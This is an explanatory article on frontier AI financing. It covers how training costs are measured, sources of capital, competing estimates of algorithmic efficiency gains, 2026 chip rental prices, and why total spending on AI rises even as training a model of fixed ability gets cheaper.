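# How falling training-compute costs shape the financing of frontier AI development

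## What does a frontier AI developer have to pay for, and where can the money come from?

A frontier AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is a company whose best model is at or near the highest level of ability any model has reached. These companies train their models by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. Reaching a given level of ability costs less each year as chips and methods improve, but total spending is rising. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described computing costs as plummeting while usage grew even faster, and put that year's investment by the hyperscalers (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, which own many of the largest data centres) at nearly $700 billion.

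If training keeps getting cheaper, many developers could build large AI systems without raising large sums, and AI could come to depend less on financial markets. Whether this happens depends on what developers have to pay for and who supplies the money.

### What the money buys

Research compute is all the computing used to develop models, including experiments, failed runs, the generation of artificial training data and the final training run, which produces the model that the company releases. "The cost of training" a model often means the cost of the final run alone, which can be a small part of the total. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, estimated that final runs took roughly a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) assumed that a model's whole development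 takes only 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run, based on evidence from older models such as GPT-3. The two figures are not quite comparable, because a year's research budget also covers work on models that are released later or never.

Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. Unlike a training run, it continues for as long as people use the model, and its cost rises with every question they ask. The industry calls inference for customers "serving". Developers also run their own models internally, for instance to write code, and Anthropic counts that use as research and development, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* explains. Anthropic treats its computing as one shared pool, so a chip that helps to train a model one week can serve customers the next. It does not disclose how it divides the pool's cost, so any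 published split between training and serving depends partly on accounting choices.

This computing needs infrastructure: chips, servers, network cables, buildings, cooling and a connection to the power grid. Spending on such long-lived assets is called capital expenditure, or capex, and most of it comes early. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion and the operating cost at $0.9 billion a year. When a developer rents its chips, the owner pays the capex and the developer pays for the same chips through its research and inference bills. Adding those bills to the owner's capex therefore counts the chips twice.

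Staff and data make up the rest. Cottier and colleagues found that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the development cost of four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, or 19 to 33 per cent if the shares that employees received as part of their pay are excluded. A company that pays its engineers in shares saves cash but gives up ownership, much as it would by selling shares to an investor. Data costs include licences from publishers and fees to people who write or grade examples for the model to learn from. Developers also have selling costs, such as the cut of the revenue that a cloud company keeps when it resells their model.

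### Three prices for the same computing

Correct estimates of what a model cost can differ by a factor of ten or more. For example, a hypothetical developer needs 10,000 chips for three months, or about 2,200 hours, for a total of 22 million chip-hours. Each chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server and the network.

If the developer buys the chips, it pays $400 million at the start. This is the up-front cost.

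But the chips still work after the three months, so it would be odd to charge their whole price to one model. If they stay useful for four years and lose value evenly, they cost $100 million a year, or $25 million for three months. With $2 million for electricity, the amortised cost of the training run is $27 million.

The developer can instead rent chips, which would cost $55 million at $2.50 per chip-hour. Rent normally exceeds amortised cost because the owner has to earn a profit and cover the hours when chips stand idle. Cottier and colleagues found that estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high on average as those based on amortised cost. They think the rental estimates overstate what the largest developers spend, because these companies mostly own their hardware or negotiate private terms.

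Their own rule for amortising is less simple than the even four-year charge. They assume that a chip loses value because better ones keep appearing, at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves it worth about 72 per cent of its price after one year. For a training run their approximation is

amortised hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is 0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10. Applied to the invented case with new chips, the formula gives about $32 million before electricity, against $25 million under the even charge. The choice of rule moves the answer somewhat. The choice between amortised and up-front cost moves it far more: for GPT-4 the same researchers estimated $40 million amortised, energy included, and $800 million to acquire the hardware.

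They recommend amortised cost for studying the economics of training and using models over a long period, and up-front cost for judging how much capital a newcomer needs and how much it stands to lose. Up-front cost is usually the relevant measure for questions of finance, but the developer may not be the one who pays it. If a developer rents for $55 million, the company it rents from still has to cover the $400 million outlay.

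The gap also explains how a profitable company can run short of cash. Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates before investment spending, and free cash flow is what remains after capex. Suppose the buyer in the example has an operating cash flow of $150 million a year. That is more than the $100 million annual cost of the chips when spread over four years. But the buyer pays the full $400 million in the year of purchase, so its free cash flow that year is minus $250 million, which it must cover from savings or outside funding.

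### Who supplies the money

The simplest source of money is revenue from customers, who pay by subscription or by the amount of text the model processes and generates. They expect a working product in return, but they get no share of the company and the developer doesn't have to repay them. If sales disappoint, the existing owners bear the loss. However, a developer orders much of its computing long before the customers who will use it have paid anything.

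Some developers belong to a larger company and can draw on its profits. Google's AI research can use profits from Alphabet's advertising business, and Meta's can use profits from Facebook and Instagram. The parent's shareholders bear the risk, often without having chosen the particular project. They expect the investment to earn more than the money would have earned elsewhere, whether the parent invested it or paid it out to them.

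An independent developer sells equity, or shares in the company. While the company is private, it sells them in funding rounds to venture capital funds, large institutions or other technology companies. The buyers have no right to get their money back and may lose all of it, but they accept this because their possible gain is unlimited. Selling new shares dilutes the existing owners' stakes. For example, if investors value a company at $900 million and it sells them $100 million of new shares, the earlier owners keep 90 per cent of it. According to S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026), raising equity had become harder for the biggest AI developers because of this dilution and because venture funds have limited money to invest.

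Cloud companies that buy a stake in an AI developer also hope to gain a large customer. Amazon and Google have both put billions into Anthropic, and both sell it computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Part of the money has come as convertible notes, which are loans that the holder can exchange for shares. These give an investor a lender's claim if the company does badly and an owner's gains if it does well. They also distort the issuing company's accounts, because an increase in the notes' value counts as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Such changes in the value of notes and similar instruments made up $72.4 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026.

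A company that lists on a stock market can sell shares to the public. The first such sale is an initial public offering (IPO), and the company must first publish a prospectus describing its finances and risks. Public shareholders bear the same risk of loss as private ones, but they can sell on any trading day. They want growth in the share price, sometimes dividends, and usually a say in how the company is run, though they may not get much of one. Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* reported that Anthropic's prospectus offers ordinary investors one vote per share while its founders keep 50.1 per cent of the votes on key matters. The company also may not receive all the money from an IPO, because existing shareholders may sell some of their own shares at the same time and keep the proceeds.

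A company that takes on debt promises to pay interest and return the sum on a fixed date, and it must pay its lenders before its shareholders receive anything. A bond is a loan that the company divides into tradable pieces and sells to many investors. Bondholders lose money if the borrower defaults, or if they have to sell when the bond's price is down. Even if the borrower becomes ten times as valuable, they receive only the agreed interest. So they care much more about bad outcomes than good ones, and they look for a long record of steady cash flow, which a hyperscaler has but a young, very fast-growing developer lacks.

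Private credit fills part of that gap. Investment funds and insurers lend directly, on terms they negotiate with the borrower, and commonly take collateral, an asset they can seize if payments stop. They can divide the risk between senior lenders, who are repaid first, and junior lenders, who charge more interest because they are repaid later. In one loan package for chips that Anthropic will use, the junior lenders asked for 8.5 per cent interest and most of the senior lenders took 5.75 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), though a supplier had also promised to cover part of the senior lenders' losses.

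With a lease, the developer pays rent for equipment or a building that someone else owns. The owner wants enough rent to recover the purchase price and earn a return, and takes the risk that the developer defaults or that the old chips sell for little when the lease ends. The developer risks paying for capacity it doesn't need. Many cloud computing contracts are not leases but have a similar effect, because they include a minimum purchase commitment that the customer owes whether or not it uses the computing. S&P Global warned that arrangements using borrowed hardware can create huge obligations that do not appear as ordinary debt in a company's financial statements.

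### Why companies reach for their own cash first

*The Capital Structure Puzzle* (Myers, 1984) describes a "pecking order" in which firms use their own cash first, then borrow, then issue hybrids such as convertible notes, and sell new shares only as a last resort. Myers and Nicholas Majluf's explanation starts from the fact that managers know more about their company than investors do.

Suppose a company needs $100 million for a project that would add $20 million to its value after all costs. The managers know that investors are undervaluing the company, so that the new shares they would have to hand over for $100 million are really worth $130 million. Selling them gives $30 million to newcomers for the sake of a $20 million gain. Managers who act for the existing owners will drop a perfectly good project. In general they sell shares only when

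y > ΔN

where y is the value that the project adds and ΔN is the true worth of the new shares minus the money they bring in. Investors can work this out too. They infer that a company offering shares is less likely to be one whose shares are a bargain, and they mark the price down when it announces the sale. Debt suffers less from the problem, because a lender's payment is fixed and depends less on what the managers know. A company that spends its own cash has no outsider to convince.

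American data from the time fit the pattern. Myers reports that between 1973 and 1982, non-financial corporations covered an average of 62 per cent of their capital expenditure with internally generated cash, and that net new share issues never supplied more than 6 per cent of their outside finance. He also admits that many firms sell shares when they could easily borrow. Researchers who later tested the pecking order found it to be a weak predictor on its own, and attributed the effect they did find more to conflicts of interest than to hidden information.

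Myers also discusses the rival trade-off theory, in which a company borrows until the tax advantage of paying interest no longer outweighs the expected cost of financial trouble. That cost is highest for firms whose worth lies in specialised knowledge or future growth, which lose value quickly in a crisis. On this theory, a young AI developer should borrow cautiously, at least against its own prospects, whereas on the pecking-order theory it should borrow before selling shares. Under both theories, the amount of cash a company already has matters a great deal.

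### The claim in three parts

The argument that cheaper training will free AI from financial markets contains three statements, and each can be true or false without settling the others:

1. Training a model of a fixed level of ability gets cheaper over time.
2. Cheaper training lets many developers compete without large capital raises.
3. Frontier AI therefore needs financial markets less.

The claim that training costs are falling is about what it will cost next year to train a model as good as one that exists today, not what it will cost to train a better one.

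Whether a developer can afford to compete depends on what it has to match. A developer that reaches a level of ability after another has done so can skip many of the experiments that failed. Epoch AI points out that if most research spending goes on exploration, a competitor who learns what worked could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. Cottier and colleagues, writing about the frontier itself, expected that if spending kept growing, only the best-funded organisations would be able to pay for the largest training runs. A developer that can afford to train a model may still be unable to afford to serve it to millions of people.

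The effect on financial markets depends on the total outside capital raised, meaning money from investors or lenders rather than a company's own earnings. Ten developers that raise $1 billion each draw as much from investors as one that raises $10 billion. The total must also include money that others raise on a developer's behalf, because a company that leases all its chips may report little debt even if the chips' owner borrowed their full price.

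## How fast is it getting cheaper to train a model of a given ability?

The computing cost of a training run depends on how many arithmetic operations the run needs and what each one costs. The industry counts these operations in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. For a developer that rents its chips,

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Chip speed is the most operations a chip can do in a second, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Utilisation is the share of that top speed the run achieves. It is always well below 100 per cent, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

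An H100, an AI chip Nvidia launched in 2022, can do at most about 10^15 of the operations relevant to training each second. At 40 per cent utilisation, it does 4 × 10^14 a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million. Finishing it in three months requires about 32,000 chips, which cost almost $1.3 billion to buy at $40,000 each.

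By late 2026, $2 an hour was too low. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a mid-October price of $2.74 from an index of completed rentals, which gives more weight to larger volumes, and a median advertised price of $3.53 across 36 listings. At those prices, the same run would cost $190 million or $245 million. A developer renting tens of thousands of chips would probably pay closer to the lower price.

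Training a model of a given ability gets cheaper if each computing operation costs less, or if developers improve algorithmic efficiency, meaning they need fewer operations to reach that ability. In 2026, algorithmic efficiency kept improving while the rental price of computing went up.

### The price of an operation

Epoch AI estimates that, over the long run, chips have delivered 30 per cent more operations per dollar each year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay that disputes several popular estimates of AI's efficiency gains. At that rate, the price of an operation falls by 23 per cent a year, and a dollar buys about six times as many operations after seven years.

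Rental prices did not follow this trend in 2026. They fell in the first quarter and began to recover in April and May, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). By the autumn they were far above their January level. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, using data from the computing marketplace Ornn, found increases of 160 per cent for Nvidia's H200, 120 per cent for its newer B200 and 35 per cent for the H100. The six-year-old A100 also cost more to rent than at the start of the year.

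Prices also swung a lot from month to month. Ornn's H100 price rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), published on the Korean site iNews24. The report linked the rise to a shortage of Nvidia's newest chips, which pushed customers back to older ones. In the worked example, this rise would have increased the bill from $187 million to $228 million without any change in the model or the chips. Cloud companies raised their list prices too. Nebius, which rents out AI chips, increased its on-demand rates for four types of Nvidia chip by 17 to 21 per cent from 1 October, according to *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026).

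Switching to newer chips would not have saved a renter much. In early September a B200 cost $6.75 an hour to rent, about twice as much as an H100. By Nvidia's specifications it is roughly 2.3 times as fast at the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so at equal utilisation each operation cost only about 10 per cent less. A developer that can train with less precise arithmetic, which the B200 does even faster, would save more.

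Memory is also putting upward pressure on chip costs. Epoch AI found that high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor, accounted for 63 per cent of the cost of AI chip components by May 2026, up from 52 per cent in early 2024. If spending on a chip's other components had stayed the same, spending on its memory would have risen by 57 per cent. But newer chips also carry more memory, so the figures do not show how much of the increase comes from a higher price per gigabyte.

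Computing therefore became more expensive during 2026 for companies that rent at market prices. Companies that already owned their chips paid no more for them, but they could have earned more than before by renting them out instead of using them for training. Under the depreciation rule in the previous section, a chip loses 28 per cent of its value in a year, but the rental value of an H100 rose in 2026. The cause seems to be scarcity, which could end when supply catches up or demand weakens. It would be a mistake to assume either that the 2026 increase will continue or that cheaper hardware will lower the bill every year.

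### How many operations a given ability takes

The fall in the number of operations is much larger, and researchers disagree widely about its size, partly because they can't observe it directly. They have to decide what counts as the same ability, estimate how much computing each developer used, and separate the effects of better methods from those of bigger runs.

One influential estimate, from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, is that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about three each year between 2012 and 2023. As MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) notes, their work covered only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for good answers.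 This second stage can add a great deal of ability that a pretraining measure misses.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured ability by test results instead. No single test works over a long period, because weak models score nothing on hard tests and strong models get full marks on easy ones. The researchers combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, and assumed that

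score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the test, α is how sharply scores on that test rise with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the test scores 50 per cent. Because many models took several of the same tests, a computer can find the values of C, D and α that fit all the scores best. This puts every model on one scale, including models that never took the same test.

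They then related ability to training compute:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here F is the number of FLOP, k is how much ability rises with more computing, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, the researchers compared models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way. They had enough data for only three families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a fixed ability fell by a factor of

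e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 per year

The estimate is very sensitive to k. A lower k means that extra computing adds less ability, so better methods must explain more of the progress. The Llama 2 family, with a k of 0.20, implies a 4-fold gain a year, and the Llama 3.1 family, with a k of 0.12, implies a 20-fold gain. With statistical uncertainty included, the estimates range from no gain to a 50-fold gain a year. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their central estimate rose to 9-fold a year when they tracked the models with the most efficient methods rather than the most capable ones.

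MIRI, an AI safety non-profit, published a simpler calculation in December 2025. For each of a series of ability levels, it fitted a line through the models released between 2023 and 2025 that had set a new low for the training compute used to reach that level. The slope shows how fast the required compute fell. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to the levels the author considered more informative was about 60-fold. For the following year, the author expected a fall of around 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200.

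Two models from the Chinese developer Alibaba suggest that gains of this size are possible. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, did better on tests, and took about a tenth of the training compute. That is equivalent to a roughly 40-fold reduction in compute per year. However, the newer model is more expensive to use because it writes much longer answers while it works through a problem, so part of the cost moved from training to inference.

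Critics objected that a few inefficient models drive the high estimates. They usually point to Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, because many researchers believe their developers made up for weaker methods by using more computing. If such a model is the first to reach a level of ability, the next model to match it looks like a breakthrough. Grok 3 was the first in the data to reach one of the higher levels. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less computing, by outside estimates, but methods had not improved that much in a week.

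The objection was only partly right. Removing the two models left the median at 16 times a year and lowered the weighted average from 57 to 44. But the method is still noisy. The slopes for single levels ranged from 2 times a year to about 30,000, and the highest figure cannot be a real rate of progress. Some of the levels are based on just two or three models.

A more basic reason for the gap between 6 and 16 is that the higher estimate includes distilled models, which learn from the answers of a stronger model. Ho and colleagues left them out because the computing spent on the stronger model complicates the comparison. Including them is reasonable for a follower that wants to match an existing model, since the stronger model already exists and may be available to learn from. But somebody had to pay for the stronger model first, and a developer at the frontier has no better model to copy.

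The higher estimate also leaves out most of the computing used for reinforcement learning. This was probably small for many models in the data, but it was large for some recent ones, such as Grok 4. Newer models have also had more opportunity to train on material that resembles the tests. For these reasons, 16 or more looks too high as a measure of how fast the total cost of training falls.

### Gains that depend on size

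All these estimates assume that a better method helps small and large training runs equally. Hans Gundlach and colleagues dispute this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses at length. They trace most of the measured progress to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the run. One is the move from the LSTM, an older model design, to the transformer, which today's language models use. The other is a 2022 correction to the balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from.

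Suppose the transformer needs a tenth as much compute as an LSTM for a small run in 2018, and a hundredth as much for a very large run in 2025. A researcher who compares the two dates will record a further tenfold gain in efficiency, even if nobody changed the transformer. The gain is real for a company that trains at the larger size, but it comes from spending more, so a developer with a small budget won't get it.

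Other improvements in model design look modest by comparison. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that mixture-of-experts, a technique that uses only part of the model for each piece of text, gave roughly a twofold gain, and that five other well-known changes together gave less than a 1.5-fold gain. The essay's author, who admits to having no experience of training language models, guesses that such improvements to the core methods have added up to less than a factor of ten since 2018, excluding the transformer and the 2022 correction. Gundlach and colleagues' evidence stops in mid-2023, before reinforcement learning became a large part of training.

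GPT-2 provides a check in dollars. OpenAI's model cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Seven years later, researcher Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, using eight H100s for three hours. The cost fell 600-fold, or about 2.5 times a year. If cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of six, as the essay assumes, better methods and data account for a factor of 100, or 1.9 times a year. This is only one case, and the model is very small by current standards, but Gundlach and colleagues' argument implies a slower rate at that size.

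The essay also warns against counting the same saving twice. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that improvements were worth a gain of about 4 times a year, including ways of running a model more efficiently on its hardware. In the cost formula, software that raises utilisation from 30 to 40 per cent cuts the bill by a quarter by lowering the price of each operation. An analyst who also counts that software as algorithmic progress and multiplies the two will overstate the fall in costs.

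### What the rates imply

The choice of estimate makes a large difference after only two years. The table shows the computing cost of matching a model whose final training run cost $100 million, if the price per operation stays constant.

| Efficiency gain per year | After one year | After two years | Time until the cost is $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $33 million | $11 million | 4.2 years |
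| 6 times | $17 million | $2.8 million | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | $6.3 million | $0.4 million | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | $1.7 million | $0.03 million | 1.1 years |

If training gets 3 times cheaper each year, a start-up still needs substantial funding to repeat a two-year-old result, whereas at 16 times a university department could pay for the training run. For planning, 3 is a cautious figure for a large model because it leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning. About 6 is a reasonable central estimate, though the data behind it are thin. Rates of 16 and above are most plausible for a developer behind the frontier that can train on a stronger model's answers, and even then they cover only part of the computing. All these figures exclude the costs of staff, data and failed experiments.

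Rising chip rents can offset some of the gain. If a developer on H100s needed a third as much computing as a year before but paid 35 per cent more per hour, its bill would fall by a factor of 2.2 instead of 3. On H200s, whose rent rose by 160 per cent, the bill would fall by only 13 per cent. If the computing needed fell by a factor of 6 instead, the bill on H200s would still fall by more than half. So the first part of the claim, that a fixed level of ability gets cheaper to train, holds for most combinations of these numbers even in a year of scarce chips, though the saving can be very small.

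### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Most of these estimates rely on outsiders' guesses about how much computing the leading companies use. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, published the trend in the company's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he also said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Kaplan attributed this to rapid algorithmic progress.

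*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, notes that laws in California and New York use 10^26 FLOP as a threshold for regulating frontier models. Many people had assumed that leading models needed more than that. Kaplan argued that training compute had become a poor guide to ability, and Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added that in many cases the company had used far less than 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan thought that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever exceeding the threshold in a single training run.

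At October's rental price, 10^26 FLOP cost $190 million. This is only a rough guide to the cost of an Anthropic training run, because the company uses several kinds of chip on privately negotiated terms. But Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, about 50 times that $190 million. 凤凰网 reported that Kaplan still described computing as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning all need it.

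His data also show that an estimate of how fast it is getting cheaper to reach a given ability may depend heavily on which measure the researcher picks. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability, Radar Digital reported. Someone who measured efficiency by pretraining loss would see no progress across the three. At OpenAI, loss has fallen 4 to 10 times faster since the start of 2026 than it did before, but test scores have not accelerated to match.

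METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, looked at Anthropic's internal records. It found that the company's scores on the ability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Training compute may still have grown and contributed to the scores, but METR was confident that its growth had not sped up enough to explain the acceleration. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, which also uses compute.

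If efficiency gains sped up in the same proportion as the scores, 3 times a year would become about 8, and 6 times would become about 30. That is a large assumption, because METR measured how fast ability rose, not how fast the cost of a fixed ability fell. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative from what METR could publish. McCandlish defended the cuts partly by arguing that the details could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The company that discovered the most recent savings may therefore be able to use them well before they lower anyone else's training costs.

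## Why does spending on the most advanced models rise as training gets cheaper?

Matching an existing model costs less each year, but the largest training runs have become far more expensive. According to Epoch AI's table of amortised costs, the final training run for GPT-4 cost about $40 million in 2023, and the one for xAI's Grok 4 cost about $500 million in 2025.

### The rising cost of the largest runs

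The best-known estimate of the trend comes from *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which covers models that were among the ten with the most training compute when they came out. The original version gave results for 45 models, and a revised version uses 41. Both versions estimate that the amortised cost of the final training run, including energy, had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, or about 1,100-fold over eight years.

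The researchers used three costing methods. The first, amortised cost, produced the 2.4-fold rate. The second, based on rental prices, gives growth of 2.5-fold or 2.6-fold a year, depending on the version. The close match is only limited evidence that the rates are right, because both methods use the same estimates of chip-hours, and an error in those estimates would affect both trends. Leaving out models trained on Google's own chips, which have no public purchase price, raises the growth rate to about 3-fold a year.

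Under the first method, AI chips made up an average of 44 per cent of the cost of a final training run. The rest of the servers accounted for 29 per cent, the network connecting them for 17 per cent and energy for 9 per cent.

The third method adds the cost of experiments and research staff. The researchers applied it to only four models, because it requires a list of the people who worked on each. Hardware made up 47 to 64 per cent of the total, energy 2 to 6 per cent, and staff the rest. Cottier and colleagues found that the staff share hardly changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, even though the hardware cost of development rose from $4 million to $90 million and the number of listed contributors rose from 25 to 284. Spending on people therefore seems to have kept pace with spending on computing, at least at OpenAI in those years.

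More recent figures point to faster growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. It also estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, and that a dollar has bought 49 per cent more chip performance each year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives cost growth of about 3.4-fold a year, which roughly matches the 3.5-fold estimate. Starting from GPT-4, growth of 2.4-fold a year would have produced a $300 million run by July 2025, and growth of 3.5-fold a $730 million run. The cost of Grok 4 falls between the two.

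The evidence after that is thin. Epoch AI's cost table contains no model from 2026. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's data to July 2026, and the most expensive known run cost only about ten times as much as GPT-4. The 2.4-fold trend implied about 18 times by then. Either growth slowed or the most expensive runs are missing from the data. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that little is known about the training compute of closed models released after early 2025.

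### How much Anthropic's disclosure changes

Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which makes a slowdown more believable. At Grok 4's cost per operation, 10^26 FLOP costs about $100 million on an amortised basis. That is 2.5 times the cost of GPT-4, whereas the trend implied a 14-fold rise in three years. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning, so a large second stage of training can't explain the gap.

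But Vladimir Nesov pointed out in the same thread that Anthropic's largest models could be exceptions that used more than 10^26 FLOP. He guessed at 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0 and 1.5 × 10^27 for the model whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed to January 2027. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, so other developers may need more computing for the same result.

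The disclosure casts little doubt on the estimates for 2016 to 2023, which concern other companies' models. It casts more doubt on treating the trend as the price of being at the frontier. Cottier and colleagues selected models by how much computing they used, so their sample would exclude a very capable model that used little. The 2.4-fold rate describes the largest training runs, which by 2026 may no longer produce the best models.

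Total spending on computing is a more reliable guide, and it has grown faster than the cost of individual runs. Anthropic's bill was nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts OpenAI's growth at 3-fold a year. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they don't measure the cost of developing models. But they show that a company can keep most of its training runs fairly small and still need about 90 times as much money for computing, at an annual rate, as it did three years earlier.

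### Access and performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how cheaper training can help small developers without removing the advantage of large ones. Whether a gain in efficiency comes from hardware or from algorithms, it has two effects:

- The access effect: a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it.
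- The performance effect: a given budget buys higher performance, so every developer can go further than before.

The cost of training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, which is an example of the access effect. But a developer that still had $1,000 to spend in 2021 could train a much better classifier.

Suppose one developer spends $1 billion on a model and another spends $10 million, and that efficiency improves 6-fold a year for both. The smaller developer reaches the larger one's present level after 2.6 years, but by then the larger one still has 100 times as much effective computing (operations adjusted for how efficiently the algorithms use them). If the larger developer also triples its spending each year, the smaller one's lag grows from 2.6 years to 3.2 after one year and 3.8 after two.

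This basic account assumes that every developer has the same access to improvements and keeps its spending constant. Pilz and colleagues relax both assumptions, and each change favours the leaders. Large developers hire more researchers and increasingly keep their discoveries secret. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about the design of GPT-4 in 2023. AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, with the increase concentrated among the largest.

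A ceiling on useful performance weakens the incentive to spend more. Software has read handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer buys much of an advantage in that task, and smaller developers can catch up.

The performance effect doesn't explain why a developer would choose a larger budget, because it only describes what the developer could do with a constant one.

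### When a developer should spend more

The following calculation is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let S be what a developer spends on a model and a the efficiency of that spending, so that aS is its effective computing. Suppose the resulting ability is worth

value = k(aS)^α, with 0 < α < 1

Here k reflects the size of the market, and α is how strongly value responds to more effective computing. Because α is below 1, each extra dollar adds less value than the one before. The developer should keep spending until the last dollar adds exactly one dollar of value, which happens when

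αk × a^α × S^(α−1) = 1

Solving for S gives

best S = (αk)^(1/(1−α)) × a^(α/(1−α))

If α = 0.5 and k = 20, with amounts in millions of dollars, the best budget at an efficiency of 1 is $100 million, which produces a model worth $200 million. If efficiency doubles, the best budget rises to $200 million, effective computing increases fourfold, and the model is worth $400 million. The developer could train the original model for less, but it gains more by spending more on computing.

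Now suppose customers will pay nothing extra for a model more capable than the original. The developer needs the same effective computing as before, so when efficiency doubles, its spending falls from $100 million to $50 million.

On Ho and colleagues' scale, each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points. If each point were worth the same number of dollars, the best budget would not depend on efficiency. Spending rises with efficiency only if each further point is worth enough more than the last.

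| What ability is worth to the developer | Effect on spending when efficiency doubles |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond a fixed level | Halves |
| The same amount for each extra point | No change |
| k(aS)^α with α = 0.25 | Rises by 26 per cent |
| k(aS)^α with α = 0.5 | Doubles |
| k(aS)^α with α = 0.75 | Rises 8-fold |

The fixed-ability case fits developers that want to match an existing model. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train at cloud prices in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match it for a tenth of that. The rising case fits the frontier as a whole, where developers have used efficiency gains to build more capable models while also spending more. Most of Anthropic's final training runs may belong nearer the middle of the table, although its total budget clearly does not.

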